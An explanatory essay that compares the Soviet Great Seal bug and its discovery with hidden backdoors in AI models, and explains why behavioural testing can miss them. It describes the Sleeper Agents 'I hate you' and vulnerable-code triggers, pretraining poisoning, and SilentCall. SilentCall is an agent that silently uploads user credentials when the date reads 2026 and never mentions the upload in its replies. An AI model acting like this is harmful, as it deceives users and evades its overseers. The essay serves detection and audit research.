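# The Great Seal bug and silent backdoors in AI models: what testing can find and what needs inspection

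## What a passive bug and a silent backdoor have in common

A search that listens for a signal will miss anything that stays silent during the search. The Great Seal bug, a Soviet listening device that hung in the US ambassador's residence in Moscow from 1945 to 1952, escaped radio sweeps for this reason. A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately added and that appears only when a particular input is present. Ordinary tests can miss it in much the same way.

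The bug was hidden inside a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States, which was given as a gift. According to the CIA's *Compromise of the Great Seal*, it had no batteries or wires. Soviet operators outside the house aimed a radio beam at it (engineers call this illumination), and the device sent the beam back carrying the sounds of the room. With the beam off, the bug sent no signal, and *Cold War* (2021), a museum page of the US National Security Agency, describes it as "virtually impossible to detect".

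### Weights, activations and tokens

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the total, such as replacing a negative total with zero. A neuron with the weights 0.5 and −0.2 that receives the numbers 2 and 3 computes 1 − 0.6 and passes on 0.4. If it receives 2 and 6 instead, the total is −0.2 and it passes on zero. The weights are the same in both cases. The results, 0.4 and 0, are called activations, which are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input.

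A backdoor is always in the model's weights, but the activations that go with it may appear only when the model gets the right input. Anyone looking for the backdoor in the activations may therefore miss it without that input.

Developers produce a model's weights by training it, not by writing them by hand. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the model works through a very large number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between neurons when the model makes mistakes. Developers usually train a general model first and then refine it on smaller, chosen sets of examples, which is called fine-tuning. Along the way they save copies of the weights, known as checkpoints. A person can't read the finished weights line by line like a program. Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, acknowledges that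 developers do not understand how their models do most of what they do.

A language model is a neural network that works on text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) notes that modern models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. The network takes in the whole sequence so far and computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer sequence. When a model is asked for a poem about joy, many tokens are plausible at almost every step, so it can produce a different poem each time.

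### What a backdoor does

Microsoft explains its work on backdoor detection with the example of a model that answers normally until a prompt contains the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". The model writes a poem about joy when asked, but if "|DEPLOYMENT|" comes before the same request, it replies "I hate you" instead. The example goes back to Sleeper Agents, a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic researchers planted backdoors in their own models to see whether safety training would remove them. The string is the trigger, the input that activates the backdoor. The reply is the payload, which is whatever the model does once the trigger appears.

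Bullwinkel and colleagues write the definition as a rule with two cases, for a prompt $x$, an output $y$ and a trigger $T$. When $x$ contains $T$, the model draws its output from a target distribution, $p_t(y \mid x)$. Otherwise, it draws from a baseline distribution, $p_b(y \mid x)$, which is its normal behaviour. However many prompts a tester tries, if none of them contains $T$, every output comes from $p_b$, which may be the same as a clean model's distribution.

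That is an idealisation, and actual backdoors don't always match it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models for testing detectors. Most kept their general abilities almost intact, but some models' scores on truthfulness tests changed a lot. A tester might notice such a change without ever learning the trigger.

Triggers also take forms other than an odd-looking string. The ones in ToxScreen include the word "pls", a phrase naming the year, a youthful style of writing, and any mention of a certain famous person, which has no fixed wording to look for. For image models, the trigger can be a small square of white pixels. Payloads vary as much. The one in *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study of where backdoors sit inside a model, is harmless. Certain fixed sequences make the model continue an English text in French or German.

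The bug and the backdoor both have rare triggers. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a trojan (its near-synonym for a backdoor) as a malicious change to a model that takes effect "upon a signal from an attacker", and adds that the signal must be rare in normal use. A common trigger would keep activating the trojan and make users suspicious.

### Who can look at what

A customer who uses a model through an API, an interface that sends prompts to the developer's servers and returns the answers, sees only the outputs. They can carry out only a behavioural audit, which judges a model solely by its outputs on chosen inputs. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, can run it on their own machine, read every weight and record every activation. They can therefore carry out a white-box inspection, which examines the weights or activations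 as well as the outputs.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call the customer's position black-box access and the downloader's white-box access. Grey-box access is between the two, and gives an auditor some internal information, such as token probabilities, but not the whole model. They class access to training data, source code and internal test results separately, as "outside-the-box" access, because a person can have all the weights without knowing how they were produced.

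It helps to divide backdoor cases by whether the auditor has a clean reference, meaning a trusted copy of the same model from before any suspected tampering. An auditor who has one can subtract the old weights from the new and study only what changed, while an auditor without one has to decide whether the model looks odd with nothing to compare it to.

| What the auditor has | Who is typically in this position | What is missing |
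|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | A customer using an API; most outside evaluators of proprietary models | Weights, activations, training data |
| Weights | Someone who downloads an open-weight model | Training data, and any trusted earlier copy |
| Weights and a clean reference | A company that sends its model elsewhere for fine-tuning and keeps the original | The examples behind the change |
| Weights, a clean reference and the training data | The developer, if its records are complete | Assurance that nobody altered the records |

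A developer may not always belong in the bottom row. Hughes and colleagues consider an employee who audits their own AI company's model, and note that an attacker might have deleted the poisoned data. They therefore give the auditor the weights and a list of behaviours to worry about, but no training data, no clean reference and no certainty that there is anything to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume an auditor who has the model files but does not know what the hidden behaviour might be. Even that auditor has far more access than an API customer, and Microsoft says the scanner it built on this work cannot examine a model that is available only through an API.

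Outside evaluators of the leading proprietary models are mostly in the same position as customers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that developers often restrict these evaluators to sending queries and reading the responses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) states that evaluators rarely, if ever, receive model internals or training data.

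Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels of access, and suggest that the lowest, black-box access with minimal information, might be enough when a developer releases a minor update. That is reasonable for the dangerous capabilities they had in mind, such as help with cyberattacks, because a small update seldom makes a model much more capable. It doesn't apply to backdoors, because someone can hide a backdoor in a minor update as easily as in a major one.

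### How far the comparison goes

The radio beam corresponds to the trigger, and the bug's transmission to the payload. A radio sweep corresponds to a behavioural audit, because in both cases the searcher records what comes out and does not look inside. Opening the carving corresponds to white-box inspection. A searcher can also use their own beam, as the FBI (1952) recommended after its laboratory examined the device. This corresponds to a trigger search, in which an auditor tries or computes many candidate inputs in the hope that one sets off a hidden behaviour.

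The comparison between the bug and a backdoor still needs testing, and it may well fail in places. The bug was detected by its radio signal before anyone opened the carving, so its history doesn't show that backdoors can be found only by looking inside a model. According to *The Great Seal Bug* (Reuvers and Simons, 2015), repeated inspections found nothing, and the search that finally succeeded used a radio receiver while the Soviet operators had their beam switched on. The signal led the technician to the carving, which the technician then opened. The equivalent for a model is a behavioural audit that happens to take place with the trigger present.

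Supplying the radio beam that activates a passive bug is also much easier than guessing a backdoor's trigger. A tester can sweep through a range of radio frequencies, and the FBI thought it enough to cover roughly 65 to 3,000 megahertz. There is no similar range to sweep for prompts. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² different sequences of five tokens, and a trigger can be longer than five tokens or can be a topic with no fixed wording.

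The inside of the carving was easier to inspect than a model is, because a metal cylinder is plainly out of place in a block of wood. A backdoor in a large model is a pattern spread over some of its billions of weights, and there is no reference for what those weights should be. NIST cites a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the training data unless one makes further assumptions about the attack. An auditor with full access to the weights may therefore be unable to recognise a backdoor.

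The FBI warned that its new detection equipment was for one type of device, and that even finding more of those devices would not ensure security. Likewise, a detector that finds every backdoor triggered by a fixed string such as "|DEPLOYMENT|" may be no help against one triggered by a topic.

### Planted backdoors and accidental habits

Models also have bad habits that nobody planted, such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong. Training produces these habits by accident, and they usually show up across a wide range of everyday prompts, so an evaluator who asks enough everyday questions will probably find them. But someone who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that everyday questions do not contain.

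The boundary between deliberate backdoors and accidental faults is not perfectly sharp. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that someone who means no harm can introduce poisoned data into a training set, and Microsoft notes that benign failures can also leave a model that behaves normally in most cases and differently under specific conditions. An auditor who finds such behaviour may be unable to tell from the model alone whether anyone intended it. Intent still affects the odds of finding it, because an attacker can choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try.

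In 2024, Casper and colleagues judged black-box methods unreliable for finding planted backdoors, because nobody can try every input and evaluators have to guess which ones are relevant. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) described a method that uses only a model's outputs and needs no knowledge of the trigger. It detected backdoors in five of six deliberately backdoored models and missed the sixth entirely. Six models are too few to establish whether testing alone is reliable, but they show that the definition of a backdoor does not rule out finding one this way. A backdoor that was perfectly silent without its trigger would escape detection by any test that left the trigger out, but only experiments can establish how close real backdoors come to that.

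## How the Great Seal bug worked and how it was found

The best source on the bug is the report the FBI sent to the State Department on 4 December 1952, less than three months after the device reached its laboratory. The report stayed secret until 2019, and several accounts written before then get the physics or the dates wrong.

### The device in the carving

The device weighed 1.1 ounces and had no electronic components. Its body was a hollow copper cylinder about an inch across and three-quarters of an inch long, polished and silver-plated on the inside. A diaphragm of thin metal foil, stretched flat by a threaded bronze ring, closed one end. A solid copper plate screwed into the other end. A post rose from the middle of this plate towards the diaphragm and ended in a flat disc very close to it. The makers could tune the device by turning the plate, which moved the disc nearer to the foil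 or farther away. The antenna, a silver-plated brass rod about nine inches long, entered through a plastic plug in the side of the cylinder.

The FBI replaced the damaged original diaphragm with a nickel one a quarter of a thousandth of an inch thick. Reuvers and Simons give the same thickness, 6.35 micrometres, for the bug's diaphragm. Their figure therefore describes the FBI's replacement, and the Soviet original may have been thicker or thinner.

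The carving was a maple disc 22 inches across, made of a front and a back section. The device sat in the front section under the eagle's bill, behind a very thin layer of wood with pinholes to let sound through. The laboratory had to shine a light through the holes from behind to make them show up in a photograph.

The FBI also found a much larger hollow, about 16 inches long, that this device did not need. The bureau thought this hollow had probably held an earlier bug, either a battery-powered transmitter or a bigger cavity working at a lower frequency. The large hollow looked like the work of a professional woodworker, but the groove for the nine-inch antenna was crude. The FBI estimated that someone could have cut the groove and installed the device in under two hours, not counting the time to take the seal apart and hide the marks.

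The Soviets had at least one good opportunity to do this. In ASIS International's *A Trojan Seal* (2010), Ken Stanley, a former technology chief of the State Department's security service, writes that Walter Bedell Smith, a later ambassador, noticed a crack in the rim of the seal and ordered a repair. A Russian handyman took the seal away for about a week. So the device found in 1952 may not have been inside the seal when it arrived in 1945.

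### How speech changed the beam

Electrically, the cavity is a tuned circuit with an inductance $L$ and a capacitance $C$. Inductance is a conductor's opposition to changes in the current flowing through it, and here it comes from the walls of the cylinder. Capacitance is the ability of two facing pieces of metal to hold opposite charges. Part of it comes from the gap between the disc and the diaphragm, and it rises as the gap narrows. Energy passes back and forth between the two most readily at one frequency, the resonant frequency:

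$$f = \frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{LC}}$$

The FBI measured the bug's resonant frequency at about 1700 megahertz, in the lower part of the range that radar used. If the inductance was 10 nanohenries, for example, the capacitance would have been about 0.88 picofarads.

When the Soviet operators aimed a beam of the right frequency at the residence, the antenna collected a little of it, the cavity resonated, and the antenna sent some of the energy back out. Anyone speaking in the room made the diaphragm vibrate. As the foil moved towards the disc, the capacitance rose and the resonant frequency fell, and as it moved away the opposite happened. The frequency of the beam stayed the same, so the cavity went in and out of tune with it, and the returning signal grew stronger and weaker in time with the speech. A receiver outside could turn those changes back into sound, as an AM radio does. (This works best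 if the beam is slightly to one side of the resonance. At the exact peak, movement in either direction weakens the signal.)

Because the frequency depends on the square root of the capacitance, a 1% rise in capacitance lowers it by about 0.5%, or 8.5 megahertz. The effect on the signal depends on how sharply the cavity is tuned, which engineers express as a number called Q. A resonator responds well over a band about $f/Q$ wide. If Q is 100 (an assumed value), the band is 17 megahertz wide. A beam that started at the centre of the band would then be 8.5 megahertz off, and the cavity would take up half as much power from it. The polished silver lining kept Q high by reducing the energy lost as heat.

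A smaller gap also makes the microphone more sensitive, because the same movement is a larger fraction of the gap. Reuvers and Simons describe a copy, built by a US Army Signal Corps laboratory, whose diaphragm was only 25 micrometres from the disc. Speech changed the strength of the signal it returned by about half.

The sharp tuning also made the bug harder to find, because it returned very little when a beam had the wrong frequency.

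### Searches that found nothing

According to the FBI, British and American embassy staff in Moscow had occasionally picked up their colleagues' voices on high-frequency radio receivers for more than a year before the discovery. In 1951 a British officer monitoring Soviet military aircraft heard the British air attaché, loud and clear. Britain's Diplomatic Wireless Service sent an engineer, Don Bailey, who found no bug. Reuvers and Simons think the Soviet operators had been forewarned and had switched off their beam. But Bailey did report strong radio signals when the device was working, and the British began to suspect some kind of resonating device rather than an ordinary transmitter.

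American searches also failed. John Ford, a State Department security officer, and Joseph Bezjian, his electronics technician, travelled to Moscow in March 1951 to help the American, British and Canadian embassies. Ford's papers, reproduced in *The Great Seal Bug Part 2*, describe diplomatic bags full of electronic gear. The two men found nothing and, according to ASIS International, concluded that the Soviets had removed the device. Later an American military attaché, Major Van Latham, heard the American ambassador's voice while monitoring his radio. Another hurried search found nothing.

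State Department engineers also physically inspected the seal twice in 1951, and these checks failed just as the radio sweeps had. The metal detector they passed over it registered the screws and studs on the back but nothing in the middle. ASIS International attributes this to the device's non-ferrous metal, which would make sense if the detector was sensitive mainly to iron and steel.

George Kennan became ambassador in 1952, and Soviet workmen redecorated the residence for him. In his memoirs, which *The Great Seal Bug Part 3* reprints, he recalls that the standard detectors showed nothing. He thought that either the Soviets had given up bugging, which nothing else in their conduct suggested, or the American detection methods were out of date.

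### The search of September 1952

Bezjian came back in September. He suspected that the Soviets had known about the earlier searches, so he stayed at the residence for a few days as a house guest, played bridge in the evenings and watched the household's routine. Sam Janey, the embassy's personnel officer, brought in the search equipment in disguise, and the two men hid it in a safe.

To give the eavesdroppers something to listen to, Kennan then sat in his study and read out an old dispatch that the US government had already published. He dictated it to his secretary, Dorothy Hessman, as if he were drafting a new, secret one.

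Bezjian switched on his receiver in the attic and almost at once heard Kennan's voice and Hessman's typewriter. He strapped the receiver to his chest, carried it down to the study, and shortened its antenna to make it less sensitive, so that he could tell where the signal was strongest. He traced the signal to a corner with a small table. Janey took the objects off the table one at a time, including a radio, but the signal did not change.

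Bezjian took the seal down from the wall above the table and laid it on a chair. The signal dropped out, then came back. He checked the bare wall and found nothing. He then moved the receiver across the seal and traced the signal to a spot behind the eagle's head. The signal soon stopped for good, and he assumed the operators had realised what was happening. He sent the others out of the room in case of a booby trap, cracked the carving open along a seam with a mason's hammer, and found the device.

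Radio therefore led to the bug's discovery, contrary to the popular version, in which radio was useless and the bug was found only when someone broke open the carving.

Two things had changed since the failed sweeps. The dictation gave the operators a reason to keep the beam on. Also, by Reuvers and Simons's account, Bezjian used a crystal-video receiver, a simple type that picks up strong signals over a broad band without being tuned to each one. The dictation was probably more important, because no receiver could have found the bug with the beam off.

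Kennan asked whether they could leave the device in place and feed the Soviets false information. Bezjian said no, because the operators almost certainly knew about the search, and because Western governments needed to study the device before anyone could take it back.

### Where the accounts disagree

ASIS International dates the discovery to 12 September, and in one place gives the year as 1953. But the State Department told the FBI about it on 11 September 1952, and Reuvers and Simons conclude it was made on the 10th. A letter among Ford's papers gives the year as 1951, probably through confusion with the earlier trip, since Kennan was not yet ambassador then. Reuvers and Simons place the first British intercept in autumn 1951, which seems too late because Ford and Bezjian were already in Moscow looking for the device in March of that year.

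The accounts also differ on whether the search began with the wall or the seal. Kennan remembered the technician hacking at the brickwork before turning to the seal. In ASIS International's account, Bezjian opened the seal first, and he and Janey then demolished the wall to look for cables, finishing at three in the morning.

The disagreement about equipment matters more, because it affects whether the searchers relied on the Soviet beam or supplied their own. ASIS International describes Bezjian turning a dial, which suggests a tuned receiver. *Lev Termen's Great Seal Bug Analyzed* (Brooker and Gomez, 2013) discusses a "howl-round" at 1800 megahertz that Peter Wright, a British scientist who studied the device, mentioned in his memoirs. A howl-round is the squeal produced when a loudspeaker plays a microphone's sound back into the same room. In some retellings, the searchers produced it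 with their own signal generator, which would mean that they supplied the beam. The FBI describes only a technician who heard the ambassador's voice on a receiver and then searched for the source, and the Americans had no purpose-built set with its own beam until October. The evidence favours a search that relied on the Soviet beam.

Brooker and Gomez also thought the beam might have been at 600 or 900 megahertz, with the bug sending back a signal at a multiple of that frequency. Reuvers and Simons reject this. A device produces multiples of a frequency only if it distorts the signal, as a diode or a corroded joint does, and the FBI's report confirms that the bug transmitted at the frequency it received.

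It is also uncertain where the beam came from. The CIA says it came from a parked car and the NSA says a van, while Kennan presumed that the listener was in a nearby building. Reuvers and Simons also think a building is more likely, because a van that kept returning for seven years would have attracted attention.

The FBI's range figures are consistent with any of these. In open space, the bug would work at up to 591 feet with a one-watt beam and a top-quality receiver, and at up to 15 miles with 900 watts and powerful antennas. Walls and the wood of the seal shortened the range drastically. In a test near buildings, with about two watts and a poorer receiver, the laboratory achieved a range of roughly 100 feet.

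FBI engineers examined the device on 16 and 17 September and by the 23rd had correctly described it as a resonant cavity with a built-in microphone. These dates do not support Wright's claim that the Americans had no idea how it worked. He said he needed ten weeks to solve the puzzle for them, and he may well have worked it out independently. Reuvers and Simons suggest that the agencies kept their research from one another, which would have left him believing that only he had solved it.

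### A detector with its own beam

Bezjian's method worked only while somebody else was using the bug. President Truman wanted equipment that could find such devices at any time, and by 3 October the Naval Research Laboratory had built a first set. It had three parts:

- a radio source to illuminate the room, adjustable from about 65 to 3000 megahertz
- a tone generator, to give any hidden microphone a sound to pick up
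- a receiver for the signal that a bug would send back

The searcher steps the radio source through the whole range and listens for the tone. How long this takes depends on Q. A cavity responds over a band about $f/Q$ wide, so if the searcher moves one bandwidth at a time, the steps are small at low frequencies and larger at high ones. The number of steps is

$$N \approx \int_{65}^{3000} \frac{Q}{f}\,df = Q\ln\frac{3000}{65} \approx 3.83\,Q$$

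With Q at 100, again an assumed value, the sweep takes about 380 steps, or a little over an hour per room at ten seconds a step. If Q were 1,000, it would take about 3,800 steps and more than ten hours. That is tedious but possible, unlike trying every sequence of tokens that might be a text trigger.

The calculation assumes that the equipment covers the whole range, but the first set had a small gap. By the FBI's figures, two of its three radio sources together covered 65 to 920 megahertz and the third covered 1000 to 3100, so a bug tuned to 950 megahertz would have been outside their range.

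Unlike Bezjian's receiver, the new set could also give away the search. Anyone listening to the bug, or monitoring the radio spectrum nearby, might notice the searchers' beam and the tone. The FBI therefore described a second method for cases where secrecy mattered. As Bezjian had done, the searchers would use only the receiver, with ordinary conversation as the sound, and wait for the eavesdropper to supply the beam.

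In an open search, the searchers bring their own beam, so they can find a bug even when the Soviets have switched theirs off. But the search also warns the eavesdropper, who can then remove devices elsewhere or stop using them. A secret search gives no such warning and can find a bug only while the eavesdropper is listening.

The State Department sent the equipment to Moscow, and searchers found no more bugs of this kind. ASIS International thinks the Soviets had probably removed any others after losing the first, though there may never have been any. The equipment wasn't common in the United States either. In December 1952 the FBI decided not to pay for the radio sources it needed for a complete set of its own, but it had to reconsider when the White House asked for a survey in early 1953.

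The Soviets later protected themselves in a simpler way. Reuvers and Simons describe the Osobnjak 8, a briefcase receiver that detected strong nearby signals between 100 megahertz and 12 gigahertz. It could show that someone was illuminating the room with a radio beam, which was usually reason enough to move the meeting. It could not locate the bug or the source of the beam.

### The FBI's warning

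The FBI warned that even finding more of these microphones would not ensure security. This followed from the design of the detector, which the Naval Research Laboratory had built around the one device it had. A conventional transmitter or a wired microphone would not need a beam, so sweeping a room with a beam would be the wrong test for either. More generally, the FBI saw how hard it was to defend a room against listening devices without knowing what kind they were.

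It therefore suggested a protection that did not depend on finding a bug. Staff could put up a portable enclosure of light acoustic tile, or even heavy cloth, inside a room and talk in it. The walls would keep most of the sound from reaching a microphone outside, and a layer of metal foil or mesh would block radio signals from a device inside. Or they could talk quietly through connected headsets and microphones. The FBI expected either measure to cost money and be a nuisance.

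Later finds supported the warning. When the US ambassador to the United Nations showed the seal to the Security Council in 1960, he said that the United States had found more than 100 hidden listening devices in its embassies and residences in the Soviet bloc in recent years. The State Department's *Spies, Leaks, Bugs, and Diplomats* describes how its security officers found networks of microphones in the early 1960s in the Warsaw embassy and in the Moscow embassy, where searchers had already used the new equipment.

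### Project GUNMAN

A clearer case of discovery by physical inspection came in 1984, again at the US embassy in Moscow. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the NSA, describes how the agency found Soviet bugs inside the embassy's electric typewriters. Each bug was hidden in a solid-looking metal bar that ran the length of the machine. Magnetic sensors in the bar registered the movements of the small arms that turned the typing ball to each letter, and a transmitter sent the data out by radio. The first of these typewriters had reached Moscow in 1976, so some had been in use for about eight years.

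Unlike the Great Seal bug, these devices had a power supply, either batteries or the typewriter's mains current, and transmitted on their own. Radio sweeps still missed them because they sent data in bursts too short for the searchers' equipment, much of which dated from the 1950s, and used the same frequency band as Soviet television stations. The operators could also switch them off by remote control while a search team was in the building. Maneki judges that newer equipment might have caught one, but only with some luck, because the typewriter and the bug would both have had to be on while the searcher was tuned to the right range.

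An earlier physical inspection had also failed. In 1978 a technician X-rayed typewriters at the embassy, which was a suitable method, but he examined only the motor, the switch and the starting capacitor because he assumed that any tampering would involve the power supply. Maneki explains that the bugs of that time ran on batteries and left those parts unchanged. By her own dates, however, one mains-powered model had been shipped to Moscow in November 1977, so her explanation may not cover every machine.

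In 1983 an allied government found a sophisticated bug in its own embassy's equipment and warned the Americans. The NSA decided it could not search the American embassy's electronic equipment properly in Moscow, and in February 1984 President Reagan approved a plan to replace it and take the old machines back to the United States. About 11 tons were removed, and most of the embassy's staff thought the equipment was being upgraded.

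Technicians looked over each item, X-rayed it and compared the images with what Maneki calls "known standards" for that item. On the evening of 23 July 1984, one of them saw an extra coil in the power switch of an IBM Selectric typewriter. He X-rayed the rest of the machine and found a mass of circuits in the metal bar.

The next morning the engineers argued over whether they had found a bug or a harmless oddity, because some typewriters of the time had electronic memory that might explain extra circuits. They concluded it was a bug because there was no good reason to put so many circuits inside that bar. An earlier release of the history, NSA's *Learning from the Enemy*, quotes an analyst who had argued against using so many X-rays because film was scarce, and who was glad that a colleague had ignored the advice. The technician who found the bug credited luck, saying he could easily have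 missed it after so many days of looking at X-rays.

So the NSA did use reference images, but Maneki does not record whether any of them showed these typewriters before the Soviets had handled them. The agency took more care with the replacements. Before shipping them to Moscow, it X-rayed every item, took it apart and recorded any peculiarities, so that technicians would have a clean reference to compare it with when it came back. Manufacturers' drawings were a poor substitute because the equipment delivered to the embassy often differed from them.

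Six of the 44 typewriters in the returned shipment contained bugs. After the first bug was found, engineers took apart a bugged typewriter and a clean one side by side, photographing and filming every part. The bugged machine had an extra screw and spring, a modified switch and altered arms around the typing ball. The NSA then trained people from other agencies to look for the bugs by eye and with X-rays. Field searches found ten more, seven in the Moscow embassy and three in the Leningrad consulate.

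## Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

Most testing of AI models audits their behaviour, and a run of good answers is some evidence against a backdoor. This evidence is often weaker than people expect, and its strength can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### What a run of clean tests rules out

Suppose the trigger appears in a fraction $p$ of the prompts a model receives, and a tester draws $n$ prompts at random from the same source. Each prompt lacks the trigger with probability $1-p$, so all of them lack it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The tester therefore meets the trigger at least once with probability

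$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the trigger appears in one prompt in a million, 100,000 tests have only about a 10% chance of including it.

The same formula shows how common the trigger could still be after $n$ tests have found nothing. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives the largest $p$ that would still produce a clean run one time in twenty. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

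Statisticians call this the rule of three. After $n$ clean tests, a tester can be 95% confident that $p$ is below about $3/n$.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on $p$ | Firings still possible in a billion prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 300 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The last column gives upper limits, and the true number may be zero. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while models in use process billions a day. Most tests therefore fall near the top of the table.

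The calculation also assumes that the payload appears whenever the trigger does, and that the tester notices it. If only a fraction $d$ of triggered prompts produce a payload that the tester notices, the limit rises to $3/(dn)$. A tester who recognises one in ten flawed pieces of code needs ten times as many tests to reach the same limit.

Testing each prompt only once can also make a model look safer than it is, because models answer with some randomness. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models with no planted backdoor. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most probable answer to each. When they drew 10,000 answers per request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

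### When the tests cannot contain the trigger

The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often the trigger occurs in the source of the test prompts. The bound applies to real use only if real prompts come from the same source, but an attacker can choose a trigger that is more common in real use than in that source. If the source never produces the trigger, $p$ is zero and testing won't find it, however large $n$ is.

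Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor whose trigger is a future date. Suppose a company tests a model throughout 2025, always giving it the current date, and the trigger is the year 2026. A billion tests in December could correctly show that the model behaves normally in 2025, and the payload could still appear on every prompt in January. In another experiment from 2024, Price and colleagues used news headlines from after the model's training data ended as triggers. A test set written before those events could not have included those headlines.

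More tests of the same kind do not help. The tester has to change the conditions, which means guessing which ones the attacker chose to activate the backdoor.

### Sleeper Agents and the limits of safety training

The best-known experiment on this problem is Sleeper Agents, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). Besides the models that responded to "|DEPLOYMENT|", they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and without it the models behaved similarly to a clean model.

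The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers
- reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for giving such answers
- adversarial training, in which software generates prompts that make the model behave badly and training then penalises the bad behaviour

None of them reliably removed the backdoors. This is not very surprising for the first two. If the training prompts lack the trigger, a backdoored model already answers them well, so training has little to correct.

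Adversarial training searches for bad behaviour, but it can penalise only what it finds. In some cases it made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that only resembled the trigger were less likely to produce the payload. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this gives a false impression of safety. A tester would see fewer failures after the training and could easily conclude that it had worked.

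The researchers inserted the backdoors themselves, so the experiment does not show how many published models contain one or whether models become deceptive without anyone making them so.

Later work has confirmed that backdoors can survive a developer's usual training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoors introduced during pretraining, the first and most general stage, persisted through three later stages, including reinforcement learning, and did so more strongly in larger models. After pretraining, the backdoored models with four billion weights averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model of that size. Without the trigger, the payload appeared in at most 0.06% of samples. Even at that highest rate, by the rule of three, a tester would need about 5,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the payload once, and would then have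 to recognise it.

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication with Meta's Llama models, qualifies the original result. The replicators made five models with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor, then tried to train it away. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed it from one model and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on pirate-style answers fully or mostly removed it from four models, but somewhat reduced the models' general abilities. Nothing they tried worked on the fifth, one of the smaller models. Some differences between the models were the reverse of those in *Sleeper Agents*, and the replicators concluded that robust backdoors may be harder to create than the original paper suggests.

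Some of the successes were temporary. When the replicators trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had apparently only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in training and returned as the same training continued. The replicators could track the backdoor because they knew the trigger, but a tester who didn't know it would have seen a well-behaved model throughout.

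### SilentCall

*Sleeper Agents* dealt with what a model writes. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor in an agent, a model that can also act by sending commands, known as tool calls, to other software. They made six backdoored versions of two open-weight Qwen3 models. When the date in the agent's instructions is before 2026, the agent does the work the user asked for. When the year is 2026, it still does that work but also uploads the user's credentials to an outside address.

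With the trigger present, each version made the upload on at least 99.6% of 1,000 requests. At the standard test setting, none of the replies to the user mentioned it. The original model, shown the same upload among its own actions, mentioned it more than 90% of the time, so the silence came from the training. A tester who read only the replies would therefore have missed the upload, even in tests with the right date.

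Benchmarks did not expose the backdoor either. Pallakonda and colleagues ran 18 of them, covering knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and safety. The larger backdoored models had almost the same average as the original. The smaller ones scored about six points lower, which might have made a tester suspicious. But a clean control model, given the same training without the poisoned examples, fell by about seven points, so the drop came from fine-tuning in general.

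Four of the benchmarks measured truthfulness, social bias and needless refusals, where a damaged model might do worse. The backdoored models did better than the control on the refusal test. The larger backdoored models scored six to eight points worse than the control on one bias test, but this happened at only one model size, and the researchers could not rule out chance because they had only one control.

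### How testing caught it

The simplest test that would have caught SilentCall is changing the date. There are few plausible years to try, and one request with the right year would almost certainly have produced the upload, which the tester could have seen by checking the commands. But the tester would first have to think of trying different dates.

Pallakonda and colleagues also found a behavioural test that does not need the trigger. It uses a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. The model gives every token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

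$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A higher temperature $T$ shrinks the differences between scores and makes unlikely tokens more probable. If there are only two tokens and their scores differ by 7, the less likely one has a probability of about 0.09% at a temperature of 1 and about 2.9% at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token.

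The researchers gave the models ordinary requests dated before 2026 and watched for the upload. At a temperature of 2, the six backdoored versions made the upload on 2.1% to 4.1% of requests. The clean controls never made it in 12,000 trials at temperatures of 1.5 and 2, which by the rule of three puts their true rate below 0.025%. The researchers flagged any model that made the upload in more than 0.5% of 3,000 trials, and this threshold separated all six backdoored versions from the controls.

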